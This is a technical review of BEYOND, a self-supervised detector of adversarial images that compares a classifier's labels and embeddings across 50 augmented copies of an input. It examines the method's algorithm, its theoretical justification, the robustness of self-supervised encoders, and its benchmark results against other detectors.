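The target classifier $c$ is the network the defender wants to protect. BEYOND uses only the label $c(x)$ that the classifier gives the input, so the defender neither retrains the classifier nor reads its inner layers.

The other network is a SimSiam encoder $f$ with frozen weights. Two smaller networks, or heads, work on its output:

- The label head $g$ is a single layer that assigns one of the classifier's classes to an image.
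- The projection head $h$ has three layers and produces the embedding $r(x)=h(f(x))$.

The encoder learns without labels, but the defender has to train the label head on labelled images, with the encoder frozen. BEYOND can then compare the head's labels with the classifier's. The method therefore would not work unchanged for a task without classes, such as matching pictures with captions.

BEYOND drops SimSiam's prediction head and compares the projections of two images directly. It also compares each altered copy with the unaltered input, whereas SimSiam trains on pairs of altered images. High similarity between a clean image and its altered copies is therefore probably a by-product of the training, though not exactly what the loss optimizes.

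Other encoders can replace SimSiam. MoCo v3 usually detected attacks slightly better, but He and colleagues chose SimSiam because its pretrained weights were easier to get. SwAV and DeepCluster v2 did somewhat worse on CIFAR-10. He and colleagues attribute this to their training, which pulls an image towards the centre of a cluster instead of towards its own altered copies.

### The 50 copies

The detector makes each copy by applying a random combination of the alterations used to train SimSiam: horizontal flips, crops, colour changes and conversion to greyscale. The copies still contain any changes an attacker made to the image, but in altered form. For instance, a flip moves those changes to the other side, and a crop cuts some of them away.

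The alterations must be mild enough that the encoder still recognises a clean image. He and colleagues also tried CutMix, which pastes part of another image into the copy, and Mixup, which blends two whole images. Both lowered the average AUC, Mixup by about nine points, but the drop was smaller when the second image contributed less.

He and colleagues fix the random seed so that BEYOND produces the same 50 copies every time it sees the same image. They do this to keep BEYOND from benefiting from randomness, because fresh random copies at every run would make an attacker's gradients noisy, which could lead to gradient masking. Resubmitting a rejected image therefore gives the same verdict, but an attacker who learns the seed knows exactly which copies to optimise against.

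The detector uses 50 copies because detection stopped improving noticeably beyond that number when He and colleagues tried 5, 10, 25, 50 and 80 copies against ordinary PGD attacks. With only four kinds of alteration, a large set contains many copies that look nearly alike, so 50 copies provide much less evidence than 50 independent tests would.

### The two counts

The classifier labels the input once. The encoder processes 51 images: the input and its copies $x_1,\dots,x_{50}$. From the results the program computes

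$$N_{\text{label}}=\big|\{i : g(f(x_i))=c(x)\}\big|,$$

$$N_{\text{sim}}=\big|\{i : \cos(r(x),r(x_i))>T_{\cos}\}\big|.$$

$N_{\text{label}}$ is the label consistency and $N_{\text{sim}}$ is the representation similarity. Both lie between 0 and 50. BEYOND rejects the input if $N_{\text{label}}<T_{\text{label}}$ or $N_{\text{sim}}<T_{\text{sim}}$.

The numbers in this example are invented. Let $T_{\cos}=0.80$, $T_{\text{label}}=35$ and $T_{\text{sim}}=38$. The classifier correctly labels a clean photograph "frog". The label head classifies 46 of the copies as frogs and four tightly cropped ones as birds. The embeddings of 47 copies have a cosine similarity above 0.80 to the input's. Since 46 exceeds $T_{\text{label}}$ and 47 exceeds $T_{\text{sim}}$, the system outputs "frog".

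An attacker now alters the photograph so that the classifier labels it "truck". The label head labels 33 copies as frogs, 11 as trucks and 6 as birds. Only the 11 truck labels match the classifier's, so the label consistency is 11. The attack has also disturbed the encoder, and 22 copies are still above 0.80. Either count alone would be enough to reject the photograph.

### A correction to the printed algorithm

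The formula for $N_{\text{sim}}$ above differs from the published one. In their 2024 paper, He and colleagues add a copy to the count when $\cos(r(x),r(x_i))<T_{\cos}$ and reject the input when the count is low. If cos means cosine similarity, as it normally does, this rule counts the copies that are unlike the input and rejects inputs with few of them.

In the example, the clean frog would score 3 and the attacked one 28, so any threshold that rejected the attacked image would also reject the clean one. A defender who set the threshold to flag 5% of clean images would flag those with the most stable embeddings and miss most attacks.

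In this line, cos probably means cosine *distance*, which is one minus the cosine similarity. A distance below 0.20 is a similarity above 0.80, so the rule would count the copies that resemble the input, 47 for the clean frog and 22 for the attacked one, and would be right to reject low counts. This reading also explains why He and colleagues, in the 2022 preprint and a workshop paper from that year, name cosine distance as their measure but count a copy when "−cos" is above a certain value. The negative of a distance is above one value exactly when the distance is below another, which agrees with the algorithm.

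No version states the correction, so it remains an inference. The 2024 paper even calls the quantity a similarity in the sentence that explains the rule. On their project page, He and colleagues again mention cosine distance and say that BEYOND flags inputs with poor representation similarity. This fits the corrected rule, but they do not print the rule there. *FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) compares its detector with BEYOND and describes BEYOND in the same way, saying that clean images tend to have features very similar to those of their neighbours, while attacked images deviate more.

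The algorithm also contains a smaller slip. The expressions $f(g(x))$ and $f(h(x))$ apply the heads before the encoder, but an image has to go through the encoder first.

### What the counts measure

Label consistency compares the classifier's label for the input with the labels that a different model, the label head, gives the copies. A low count can therefore mean that the attack fooled the classifier but not the encoder, or that the attack stopped working once the image was altered. It can also mean that nobody attacked the image and the two models label it differently.

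Representation similarity doesn't depend on the classifier, so it would be the same for an image whichever classifier the defender wanted to protect. It can reveal an attack only if the attacker's changes also disturb the encoder, which an attacker unaware of the detector did not target.

The following cases, with invented counts and the same thresholds as before, show how the tests complement each other.

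| Image | Classifier's label | Label consistency (at least 35) | Representation similarity (at least 38) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean frog | frog | 46 | 47 | accepted |
| Clean frog that the label head takes for a bird | frog | 6 | 45 | rejected |
| Attacked frog, encoder unaffected | truck | 1 | 46 | rejected |
| Attacked frog, label head also fooled | truck | 39 | 29 | rejected |
| Attacked frog, label head fooled and embeddings close | truck | 41 | 42 | accepted |

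The clean frog that the label head classifies as a bird and the attacked frog that leaves the encoder unaffected both have few matching labels and many similar embeddings. BEYOND cannot tell them apart, so it can only catch this kind of attack by also rejecting clean images on which the models disagree. When an attack also fools the label head, the labels match and only the embeddings can reveal it. An adaptive attacker aims for the case in the last row.

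Some disagreements on clean images prevent errors. If the classifier labels a clean image of a frog as a truck and the label head labels it correctly, the detector rejects the image instead of returning the wrong label. He and colleagues count such a rejection as a success in one of their accuracy measures. It is an error under Tramèr's definition, so the same system can score better on one measure than on the other.

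Both counts also discard information. A copy with a similarity of 0.81 counts as much as one with 0.99, and a label that the head assigned by a narrow margin counts as much as one assigned with high confidence. This keeps a single bad crop from dominating the result, since it can lower each count by at most one. But the similarity count also misses an attack that lowers all 50 similarities a little without pushing any below $T_{\cos}$.

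### Disagreement and false alarms

How often the models disagree depends partly on how accurate they are. He and colleagues report these accuracies on clean images, in per cent:

| Dataset | Classifier | Encoder with label head | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.53 | 90.74 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.34 | 66.04 | 9.30 |
| ImageNet | 80.86 | 68.30 | 12.56 |

The accuracy gap between the classifier and the label head is a lower limit on how often they disagree. On ImageNet, even if the classifier is right about every image that the head gets right, the classifier is right and the head wrong on 80.86 − 68.30 = 12.56% of images. If their errors were independent, this share would be 80.86% × 31.70%, or about 26%. Networks tend to misclassify the same photographs, so the true share is probably between these two figures. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives a range from 0.79% to about 8.5%.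 Two models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, so a small gap does not guarantee close agreement.

If a defender on ImageNet required most of the copies to match the classifier's label, roughly one clean image in eight, or more, would cause a false alarm. (The estimate is rough because the accuracies refer to unaltered images, while the count uses copies.) To keep the false positive rate at 5%, the defender would have to lower $T_{\text{label}}$ until more than half of these images pass. In the invented example, that could mean lowering it from 35 to 6. The attacked frog, with a label consistency of 11, would then pass too, and detecting it would depend entirely on the embeddings. So when the defender fixes the false positive rate, a weak label head leads to more missed attacks rather than more false alarms.

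These accuracies are for ResNet-18 networks on the CIFAR datasets and ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. For the main comparison with other detectors, He and colleagues used a ResNet-110 classifier on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-121 on ImageNet, which may disagree with the label head more often or less often. They call BEYOND "plug-and-play" because it works with any image classifier without retraining it. The classifier indeed needs no retraining, but $T_{\text{label}}$ depends on how often the classifier and the label head agree, so a defender who changes the classifier should set $T_{\text{label}}$ again.

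### Setting the thresholds on clean images

He and colleagues choose $T_{\text{label}}$ and $T_{\text{sim}}$ to give a false positive rate of 5%. The defender computes the counts for a set of clean images and sets the thresholds so that 5% of them fall below. This requires no attacked images.

He and colleagues don't explain how to choose $T_{\cos}$ or how to divide the 5% between the two tests, and a defender would need to know both. If each test alone flagged 5% of clean images, the two together would flag between 5% and 10%, depending on how often they flagged the same ones. For independent tests the figure would be 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Giving each test 2.5% would keep the total at or below 5%. He and colleagues also don't explain how to combine the two counts into the single suspicion score that an AUC requires.

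Because label consistency is a whole-number count, the defender can choose from only a limited set of false positive rates. If 38 of 1,000 clean images have a label consistency below 33 and 61 have one below 34, the defender can choose a rate of 3.8% or 6.1%, but nothing in between.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, give an exact procedure for their own detector, which also needs only clean data. The defender sets aside $n$ clean images that played no part in building the detector, computes their suspicion scores and sorts them from lowest to highest. For a desired false positive rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position

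$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 5,000 images and $\alpha=0.05$, this is position 4,751, which leaves at most 249 images above the threshold. If later clean images come from the same source, the expected false positive rate is at most 5%. The rule would carry over to BEYOND by using 50 minus each count as a suspicion score, with $\alpha=0.025$ for each test. Ties between whole-number counts could only lower the false positive rate.

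The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a threshold set on any one of them can do slightly worse. When Yun and colleagues set a threshold on 5,000 images and tested it on another 5,000, it flagged 5.58% of them. When the images changed severely, the original threshold could flag too many clean ones. Resetting it on clean images of the new kind brought the rate back to between 4.50% and 5.36% in five such cases.

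### History: other detectors that alter the input

Earlier detectors than BEYOND also altered an image and checked how the output changed. Feature squeezing, introduced by Xu, Evans and Qi in 2017, simplifies the image, for example by reducing the number of colour levels or smoothing it, and compares the classifier's output probabilities before and after. A large difference suggests that the original prediction depended on details that the squeezing removed. If a program keeps 16 levels that each cover 16 neighbouring values, it removes an attacker's change from 100 to 108, because both values fall into the same level, but not a change from 108 to 116, which crosses into the next level. In 2019, Hu and colleagues combined two tests of the classifier. One adds random noise and measures how much the output changes, which is expected to be more for an attacked image. The other measures how hard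 it is to find a new adversarial change by following gradients, which should be easy from a clean image. As in BEYOND, an attacker has to satisfy two conditions that may conflict.

In both older methods, the classifier under attack also evaluates the altered image. BEYOND uses a separate encoder for this, which an attacker unaware of the detector has not targeted, and it compares embeddings as well as outputs. The drawback is the disagreement between models described above.

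*TTP* (2025) uses a single altered copy of the input to detect adversarial examples for CLIP. It pads the image, measures the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and padded images, and compares the result with one fixed threshold. It doesn't compare labels, but it relies on an encoder that is also part of the system under attack.

Yun and colleagues do without a separate encoder too. Part of their detector uses a few image transformations, typically no more than six, which start out leaving the image unchanged. Training on clean images then adjusts them so that they disturb the classifier's inner features but barely change its output. For a new image, the score rises with the ratio

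$$\frac{\text{change in the output}}{\text{change in the inner features}},$$

averaged on a logarithmic scale over the transformations. A high value means that the label is unusually fragile compared with the features behind it. Since one network supplies all the measurements, two models cannot disagree and cause a false alarm, but the detector also loses BEYOND's second opinion.

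## Why would an attack disturb these relations, and where does the argument fail?

He et al. argue mathematically that an attacked image should end up further from its altered copies than a clean image does from its own. The argument requires the attack to move the image's embedding a long way and the alterations to undo much of that movement. Self-supervised training guarantees neither condition, and measurements on real encoders only partly support them.

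### The argument step by step

Near a clean image $x$, the argument treats the encoder $f$ as a linear function. The matrix of derivatives $\nabla f(x)$ gives the change in each entry of the embedding for a small change in each colour value, so a small change $\delta$ to the image shifts the embedding by about $\nabla f(x)\,\delta$. The rest follows in five steps:

1. Random noise $\hat\delta$ shifts the embedding only slightly, by $\hat s=\nabla f(x)\,\hat\delta$.
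2. An attack $\delta$ shifts it much further, by $s=\nabla f(x)\,\delta$.
3. An alteration such as a flip or a crop multiplies the image by a matrix $W$. The encoder learned to give similar embeddings to altered versions of one image, so $f(Wx)\approx f(x)$. He and colleagues assume that the derivatives match too, so that $\nabla f(Wx)\approx\nabla f(x)$.
4. The altered copy of the attacked image therefore has an embedding of about $f(x)+m$, where $m=\nabla f(x)\,W\delta$. The alteration weakens the attack, which makes $m$ shorter than $s$, though still longer than the shift that noise would cause in an altered copy.
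5. The attacked image's own embedding is about $f(x)+s$, so the gap between it and its copy is $s-m$.

(The paper writes ε for the shift $s$. The letter $s$ avoids confusion with the perturbation budget.) The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the inner product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths, then gives a lower bound on the gap:

$$\|s-m\|^2=\|s\|^2+\|m\|^2-2\langle s,m\rangle\;\ge\;\big(\|s\|-\|m\|\big)^2 .$$

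In an invented example, the attack shifts the image's embedding by 10 and the altered copy's embedding by 6. The attacked image and its copy are then at least 4 apart. If the clean image was 1 away from its copy, the attack has made the gap at least four times as large.

### Gaps in the derivation

Several objections follow from the equations themselves. They are analysis and do not come from a published critique.

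The lower bound depends on how much the alteration weakens the attack. If $m$ is as long as $s$, the bound is zero. He and colleagues assume only that the length of $m$ lies somewhere between that of the noise shift and that of $s$, which would allow a length of 9.5 in the example. The gap then depends on the angle between the two shifts:

| Length of $m$ (with $s$ of length 10) | Gap if $m$ and $s$ point the same way | Gap at a right angle | Gap if they point in opposite ways |
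|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 11.7 | 16 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 13.8 | 19.5 |

With a length of 9.5 and the same direction, the attacked image is closer to its copy (0.5) than the clean image was to its own (1). These lengths still satisfy every inequality in the derivation if the clean gap equals the noise shift in an altered copy. He and colleagues equate the two when they state their goal, but treat the clean gap as negligible at the end.

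The paper also writes the lower bound as an equality, which makes the gap exactly $\|s\|-\|m\|$. This is correct only when both shifts point the same way. The mistake understates the gap, so it doesn't harm the main conclusion, but it leads to the paper's false claim that the attack can enlarge the gap by at most the ratio of the attack's shift to the noise shift. That ratio is ten in the example, yet the gap is 11.7 times the clean one when the two shifts are at right angles.

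Another problem is that the derivation uses Euclidean distance between encoder outputs, while BEYOND uses cosine similarity after the projection head. Suppose the clean embedding is (20, 0), the attack moves it to (30, 0), and the copy's embedding is (26, 0). The embeddings of the attacked image and its copy are 4 apart, as in the example, but they point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1 and the detector would count the copy as close.

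Finally, the argument compares an attacked image only with its own original, a limitation it shares with GeoDetect's theorem. Other clean images may be far from their copies, for instance because a crop removes a small main object.

### Does an attack on the classifier reach the encoder?

An attack well aimed at the encoder moves an embedding further than random noise of the same size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a random change typically moves the embedding in any one direction about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 1/55, as far as the most effective change of the same L2 length. But an attacker unaware of the detector follows the classifier's gradients. If the encoder's gradients were unrelated to the classifier's, the attack would affect the encoder about as much as noise does.

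He and colleagues bridge this gap by citing earlier work on transferability, the tendency of attacks made on one network to fool others. But attacks do not transfer dependably. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) tested attacks made on pretrained vision encoders against other encoders. Transfer was rare and followed no clear pattern, although it was more likely between encoders of different sizes that shared a training method. It could fail even between closely related encoders. Attacked images made on DINOv2 reduced its accuracy to 0.2% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but a version of DINOv2 fully fine-tuned on ImageNet still had 92.4% accuracy on them.

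Those figures measure accuracy, but an attack can shift an embedding without changing the label. Krakover and colleagues examined the shift directly by attacking ordinary classifiers and passing the resulting images through CLIP. As the attack budget grew, the embeddings drifted in a consistent direction. A simple detector based on the distance to the end of that path had an AUC of 93.87% for FGSM and 89.21% for PGD, but only 66.31% for C&W and 66.78% for DeepFool. Attacks on one network can therefore move another network's embeddings, but attacks that keep their changes small, such as C&W and DeepFool, move them much less.

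This result is also difficult to use in support of BEYOND because Krakover and colleagues attribute it to CLIP's sensitivity to noise. If SimSiam were equally sensitive, noise would move its embeddings considerably, which would contradict the first step of the argument. SimSiam may be less sensitive, since its training rewards similar embeddings for two views of an image and CLIP's does not.

BEYOND can still detect an attack that does not transfer to the encoder, through low label consistency. The label consistency test works best in this case, whereas the representation similarity test requires some transfer. The derivation covers only representation similarity.

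He and colleagues deny that BEYOND depends on weak transfer, citing an adaptive attack that targets the classifier and the label head but not the similarity test. BEYOND's AUC against this attack was still 82.03% on CIFAR-10 and 90.58% on CIFAR-100, so the similarity test contributes to detection when an attack targets the label head. However, the attacker computed the perturbations through the encoder, so the result does not show how far an attack on the classifier alone moves the embedding.

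The paper reports separate results for the two tests only under adaptive attacks. Separate results under detector-unaware attacks would settle the matter. The paper also includes plots in which attacked embeddings lie apart from their copies, but these are weak evidence for a claim about distance because they use t-SNE, which reduces embeddings to two dimensions without preserving distances.

### Invariance to alterations is not invariance to attacks

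The detector would fail if the encoder gave every image exactly the same embedding as its altered copies, even though the argument treats near-equality of these embeddings as a strength. This also comes from analysis of the equations. Suppose that $f(Wz)=f(z)$ for every image $z$. The attacked image would then have the same embedding as its copies, however far the attack had moved it. Differentiating both sides gives $\nabla f(Wx)W=\nabla f(x)$, so $m=s$ and the gap in the derivation is zero.

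BEYOND therefore needs an encoder that is nearly invariant on clean images and loses this invariance on attacked ones. That is plausible, because the encoder was trained only on ordinary photographs, and nothing in that training taught it to give an attacked image and its copies similar embeddings. But the training does not guarantee the loss of invariance. Neither does the assumption of matching derivatives, which can fail even where the function's values match.

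The difference between ordinary alterations and worst-case changes is large in practice. Pulfer and colleagues trained a classifier on top of a small, frozen DINOv2 encoder and tested it on photographs from the PascalVOC dataset:

| Change to the image | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 96.3 |
| Greyscale | 96.3 |
| Horizontal flip | 95.9 |
| Strong JPEG compression | 95.8 |
| Rotation by 90° | 88.5 |
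| Vertical flip | 87.9 |
| Adversarial attack | 0.0 |

The attack's average strength was set so that colour values typically changed by about 2.6 steps out of 255. A horizontal flip changes far more of the raw values but causes a drop of less than half a percentage point.

Stronger alterations during training do not seem to close this gap. Çağatan and colleagues compared versions of BYOL, which is closely related to SimSiam and also learns by matching two views of an image. Attacks made for individual images reduced standard BYOL's accuracy by 56% relative to its accuracy on clean images. The reduction was 60% for a version trained without colour changes, so learning to ignore colour changes gave little protection. The difference was somewhat larger for universal perturbations, where the attacker adds the same change to every image. These reduced accuracy by 39% for standard BYOL and 46%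 for the version trained without colour changes.

### How robust are self-supervised encoders?

He and colleagues motivate BEYOND partly by arguing that self-supervised encoders resist attacks better than supervised networks. This is in tension with an argument that requires attacks to move the encoder's embedding far. A robust encoder would help label consistency, because the label head would keep assigning the right class, but it would weaken the representation-similarity signal.

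Çağatan and colleagues made the broadest comparison of robustness. Their eight main networks, seven self-supervised and one supervised, were all ResNet-50s pretrained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images. For most tests they froze the encoder and trained only the part that performs the task. On ImageNet they used 16 kinds of universal perturbation and 18 attacks on individual images, including several versions of FGSM and PGD.

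The table shows how much the score fell under attack, relative to the clean score and averaged over the attacks for each task.

| Task | Seven self-supervised encoders | Supervised encoder |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 46–57% | 55% |
| Classification on other datasets | 51–60% | 60% |
| Segmentation (labelling each pixel) | 73–76% | 78% |
| Detecting people in photographs | 75–85% | 79% |

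Self-supervised encoders have some advantage under attack in classification, but it depends on the training method. On ImageNet, four of the seven self-supervised encoders averaged higher accuracy under attack than the supervised network, which averaged 34.5%. DINO, SwAV and SimCLR averaged slightly less. In segmentation the advantage was only a few points, and in object detection some self-supervised encoders did better than the supervised one and others did worse.

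The averages also make all the networks look more robust than they are, because they include very weak attacks. One attack can change only a single pixel, and MoCoV3, the best network overall, kept 72.64% accuracy against it, compared with 74.57% on clean images. Against a 20-step PGD attack with the larger of the study's two L-infinity budgets, MoCoV3 kept 1.06%, the supervised network kept 0.37%, and no network kept more than 1.5%. The study gives this budget as 1 without a unit. This probably means 1/255, since a budget of 1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 would let the attacker replace the whole image. If so, an eighth of the usual budget of 8/255 was enough to defeat every encoder.

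The results most relevant to BEYOND are for CIFAR-10 with a frozen encoder and a single trained layer on top, the same arrangement as BEYOND's label head. Under a weak FGSM attack, the supervised network kept 42.8% accuracy, while the self-supervised ones kept between 19.4% (SwAV) and 37.9% (SimCLR). After Çağatan and colleagues fine-tuned the whole networks on CIFAR-10, the order reversed, with the supervised network keeping 62.3% and the self-supervised ones between 66.9% and 79.9%. Even the frozen-encoder results are not an exact match for BEYOND, because SimSiam was not among the networks and BEYOND's CIFAR-10 encoder is a smaller ResNet-18.

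Architecture also matters, but its effect varies between models. Replacing the ResNet with a large vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches, reduced DINO's average drop in accuracy from 55% to 42%. MoCoV3's drop rose from 46% to 51% with the large transformer and to 61% with a smaller one. In the published version of the study, Çağatan and colleagues add that DINOv2 and MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images, were neither consistently robust nor consistently weak.

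### Attacks aimed at the encoder itself

In all these classification tests, attackers could exploit the layer that assigns the labels. Pulfer and colleagues attacked only the encoder, so the attacker does not need to know what the embedding is for. They ran PGD for 50 steps to minimise the cosine similarity between the attacked image's embedding and the original's, after subtracting the average embedding of a set of training images.

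For the small DINOv2 encoder, one version of this attack reduced classification accuracy from 96.3% to 0.1% and the segmentation score from 81.4 to 11.6. In image retrieval, where the system finds stored pictures of the same building, the score on the easy queries fell from 82.1 to 0.6. The largest DINOv2 model did only slightly better, falling from 85.2 to 7.4. The retrieval results show that an attacker can almost completely replace an image's true stored neighbours with unrelated ones.

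This attack is designed to cause the large embedding shift that the argument assumes, but it does not show how BEYOND would respond. If altering the image undoes the shift, the altered copies move back towards the original embedding and the attacked image stands out from them. Pulfer and colleagues note that their attack is not resilient to resizing or flipping, which supports the idea that alterations weaken attacks. But they did not design it to survive such changes, and an attacker who knows the detector can include them in the optimisation.

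Later work still treats these encoders as vulnerable. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) presents another attack that needs no knowledge of the task. It is designed for encoders built on attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different patches. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tests protecting DINOv2 by first dithering the image, which reduces the number of colour levels and spreads the rounding errors over nearby pixels. Part of the motivation is that some systems contain a frozen encoder, so adversarial training would require retraining everything built on it.

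### Which alterations weaken an attack?

The whole argument depends on weakening the attack, so He and colleagues derive a condition for choosing suitable alterations. Let $C$ be the encoder with its label head, which outputs a probability for each class. The true label is a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. If an attack splits the probability evenly between the correct class and one wrong class, the output lies $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}=\sqrt2/2$, or about 0.71, from the true label. If the wrong class gets all the probability, the distance is $\sqrt2$. The correct class therefore has the highest probability whenever the output for an altered copy is less than $\sqrt2/2$ from the true label.

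They assume that $C$ labels the altered clean image perfectly, so any deviation comes from the attack and is about $\nabla C(Wx)W\delta$. If the attack has an L2 length of at most $\epsilon$, the deviation stays within the limit whenever

$$\|\nabla C(Wx)W\|_2\le\frac{\sqrt2}{2\epsilon}.$$

The left side is the largest factor by which the alteration and the network together can magnify any change to the image. If it is low, no change of the permitted length can alter the copy's label, at least in the linear approximation.

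He and colleagues checked the condition on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD. Rotation met it for 99.9% of the images, colour jitter (random colour changes) for 99.0%, resizing for 74.0%, cropping for 40.7%, greyscale for 40.6%, and horizontal and vertical flips for 25.9% each. A combination of alterations similar to the one used in SimSiam's training met it for 99.7%. In their tests of BEYOND, the average AUC over four attacks was 97.09% with colour jitter, resizing and rotation, and 92.59% with greyscale, cropping and both flips.

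The difference of 4.5 points agrees with the criterion, but other explanations are possible. Vertical flips, for instance, are not part of SimSiam's training and may disturb clean images as well as attacked ones. In the DINOv2 test by Pulfer and colleagues, a vertical flip lowered accuracy on clean images by 8.4 points and a horizontal flip by 0.4. The criterion does not account for such drops, because it assumes that the network labels every altered clean image correctly.

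It is also unclear whether the criterion improves on BEYOND's standard alterations, which also include colour jitter. In a separate comparison of encoders, He and colleagues report AUCs of 97.17% for FGSM, 96.48% for PGD and 98.22% for C&W with the standard set. The set chosen by the criterion scored 97.11%, 96.55% and 98.15%. He and colleagues don't confirm that the two tests used the same settings, but if they did, using the criterion made practically no difference.

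The more serious problem, again by this report's own analysis, is that the condition requires a limit on the attack's L2 length, but the test uses a budget of 8/255 without naming the norm. If 8/255 is an L2 budget, the threshold is $0.707/0.0314$, or about 22.5. Elsewhere the paper uses 8/255 as its L-infinity budget and 0.5 as its L2 budget on CIFAR-10, so L-infinity is more likely. An L-infinity change of 8/255 can have an L2 length of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, which lowers the threshold to $0.707/1.74$, or about 0.41.

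The two thresholds differ by a factor of 55, and the paper doesn't state which one produced the percentages. If it was 22.5 and the attack had an L-infinity budget, meeting the condition would guarantee nothing, because a network with a magnification factor of 22.5 could, in the linear approximation, turn a change of length 1.74 into a deviation of about 39, and two sets of class probabilities are never more than $\sqrt2$ apart. The percentages would still rank the alterations by the network's sensitivity after each one, but they would not show that rotation or colour jitter neutralises the attack.

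## How well are attacks caught when the attacker ignores the detector?

BEYOND achieves an AUC of 98.89% to 99.28% on CIFAR-10 and 95.46% to 97.59% on ImageNet in its main results when the attacker ignores the detector. At the low false positive rates needed in practice, it misses more attacks than you would expect from these scores. Researchers who rebuilt it from the published description measured much weaker detection.

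### The comparison with other detectors

He and colleagues compared BEYOND with several detectors that use stored neighbours and with Hu and colleagues' detector, which combines two tests of the classifier. They also included a 2021 method by Mao and colleagues, which uses a self-supervised task to clean attacked images instead of rejecting them.

Two of the baselines, LID and the latent neighbourhood graph, learn from attacked examples, so each has two sets of scores. In the "unseen" setting, they were trained only on images attacked with C&W and then tested on other attacks. In the "seen" setting, they were trained on every type of attack in the test. BEYOND needs no attacked examples, so its scores are the same in both settings. The table gives the AUC on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

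| Detector | FGSM | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEYOND | 98.89 | 99.28 | 99.20 | 99.16 | 99.27 |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | 61.55 | 51.22 | 61.52 | 52.12 | 59.46 |
| LID, unseen | 71.08 | 61.33 | – | 55.56 | 66.18 |
| LID, seen | 73.61 | 67.98 | 55.68 | 56.33 | 85.94 |
| Hu and colleagues | 84.51 | 58.59 | 91.02 | 53.55 | 95.82 |
| Mao and colleagues | 95.33 | 82.61 | 83.10 | 81.95 | 85.76 |
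| Latent neighbourhood graph, unseen | 98.51 | 63.14 | – | 58.47 | 94.71 |
| Latent neighbourhood graph, seen | 99.88 | 91.39 | 89.74 | 84.03 | 98.82 |

BEYOND has the highest score in every column except FGSM, where the graph method scores higher if it was trained on that attack. BEYOND's lead is largest for PGD and AutoAttack when the graph method was not trained on them.

On ImageNet, BEYOND scored 97.59% on FGSM, 96.26% on PGD and 95.46% on C&W. The graph method scored slightly higher on FGSM (99.53%) and PGD (98.42%) after training on them, but only 86.05% on C&W. He and colleagues suggest that attacked examples provide more accurate information when the dataset is complex. They don't mention that LID also beat BEYOND on FGSM (99.24%) and PGD (98.09%) after training on them. Without that training, the graph method and LID both scored lower than BEYOND.

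The graph method's scores come from its own paper because its code is not public. He et al. matched the classifiers and budgets to those of the baselines, but they do not give the number of PGD steps or the step size, which also affect attack strength.

Some of the other baselines look surprisingly weak. Ma and colleagues reported an AUC of 98.94% for LID on CIFAR-10 against a Carlini and Wagner (C&W) type attack, but the table gives LID 55.68% against C&W, even when it was trained on that attack. The classifiers and attack settings differ, and Lu and colleagues had already found that LID's success depends on such settings. Deep k-nearest neighbours did much better against PGD on ImageNet (78.00%) than on CIFAR-10 (51.22%), although ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes. The size of BEYOND's lead may therefore depend a good deal on how the baselines were configured.

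The detector by Yun and colleagues, which has no separate encoder, achieves similar AUCs. With the same classifiers and budgets, it scored 99.85% for FGSM and 99.99% for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but only 95.95% for Square Attack. On ImageNet, it scored clearly higher than BEYOND on PGD (99.99%), matched it on FGSM (97.60%) and scored lower on C&W (91.19%). A high AUC against detector-unaware attacks therefore does not require a separate encoder or 50 altered copies.

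### Detection rates at fixed false positive rates

He et al. also report the percentage of attacked images that BEYOND flags at a fixed threshold. The first number in each cell is for a false positive rate of 5% and the second is for 3%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.16 / 76.37 | 89.80 / 81.93 | 61.05 / 51.74 |
| PGD | 82.80 / 69.50 | 85.90 / 76.00 | 89.80 / 82.20 |
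| C&W | 91.48 / 85.29 | 91.96 / 84.32 | 76.69 / 68.50 |
| AutoAttack | 93.42 / 88.33 | 90.90 / 83.91 | 84.25 / 72.06 |

At a 5% false positive rate, BEYOND misses about one in six PGD images on CIFAR-10 and almost two in five FGSM images on ImageNet. At 3%, it misses nearly half of the FGSM images on ImageNet. He et al. report no results at 1%, the rate that Carlini and Wagner recommend for evaluating detectors.

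Disagreement between the classifier and BEYOND's label head should make attacks harder to catch at a fixed false positive rate, but the results only partly support this. The accuracy gap between the two networks is largest on ImageNet, where BEYOND has its lowest detection rates of the three datasets for three of the four attacks, at a 5% false positive rate. But it detects PGD better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. It also detects three of the four attacks better on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, even though the accuracy gap is much larger on CIFAR-100.

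The low detection rate for FGSM on ImageNet may include harmless misses, where BEYOND accepted an image that the classifier still labelled correctly. FGSM takes only one step and often fails to fool the classifier. When it fails, most of the altered copies of the image will probably receive the same label as the image itself, so BEYOND may accept it. He et al. do not specify whether they removed failed attacks before computing the detection rate.

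### Why the AUC and the detection rates don't match

The AUC comparison and the detection rates come from different experiments. The AUC comparison uses a ResNet-110 classifier on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-121 on ImageNet. FGSM can change each colour value by up to 0.05, or nearly 13 steps out of 255, and PGD by up to 0.02, or about five steps. He and colleagues chose these settings to match the baselines. In the detection-rate experiment, every attack can change each value by up to eight steps, and the classifiers appear to be the paper's standard ones, a ResNet-18 for the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

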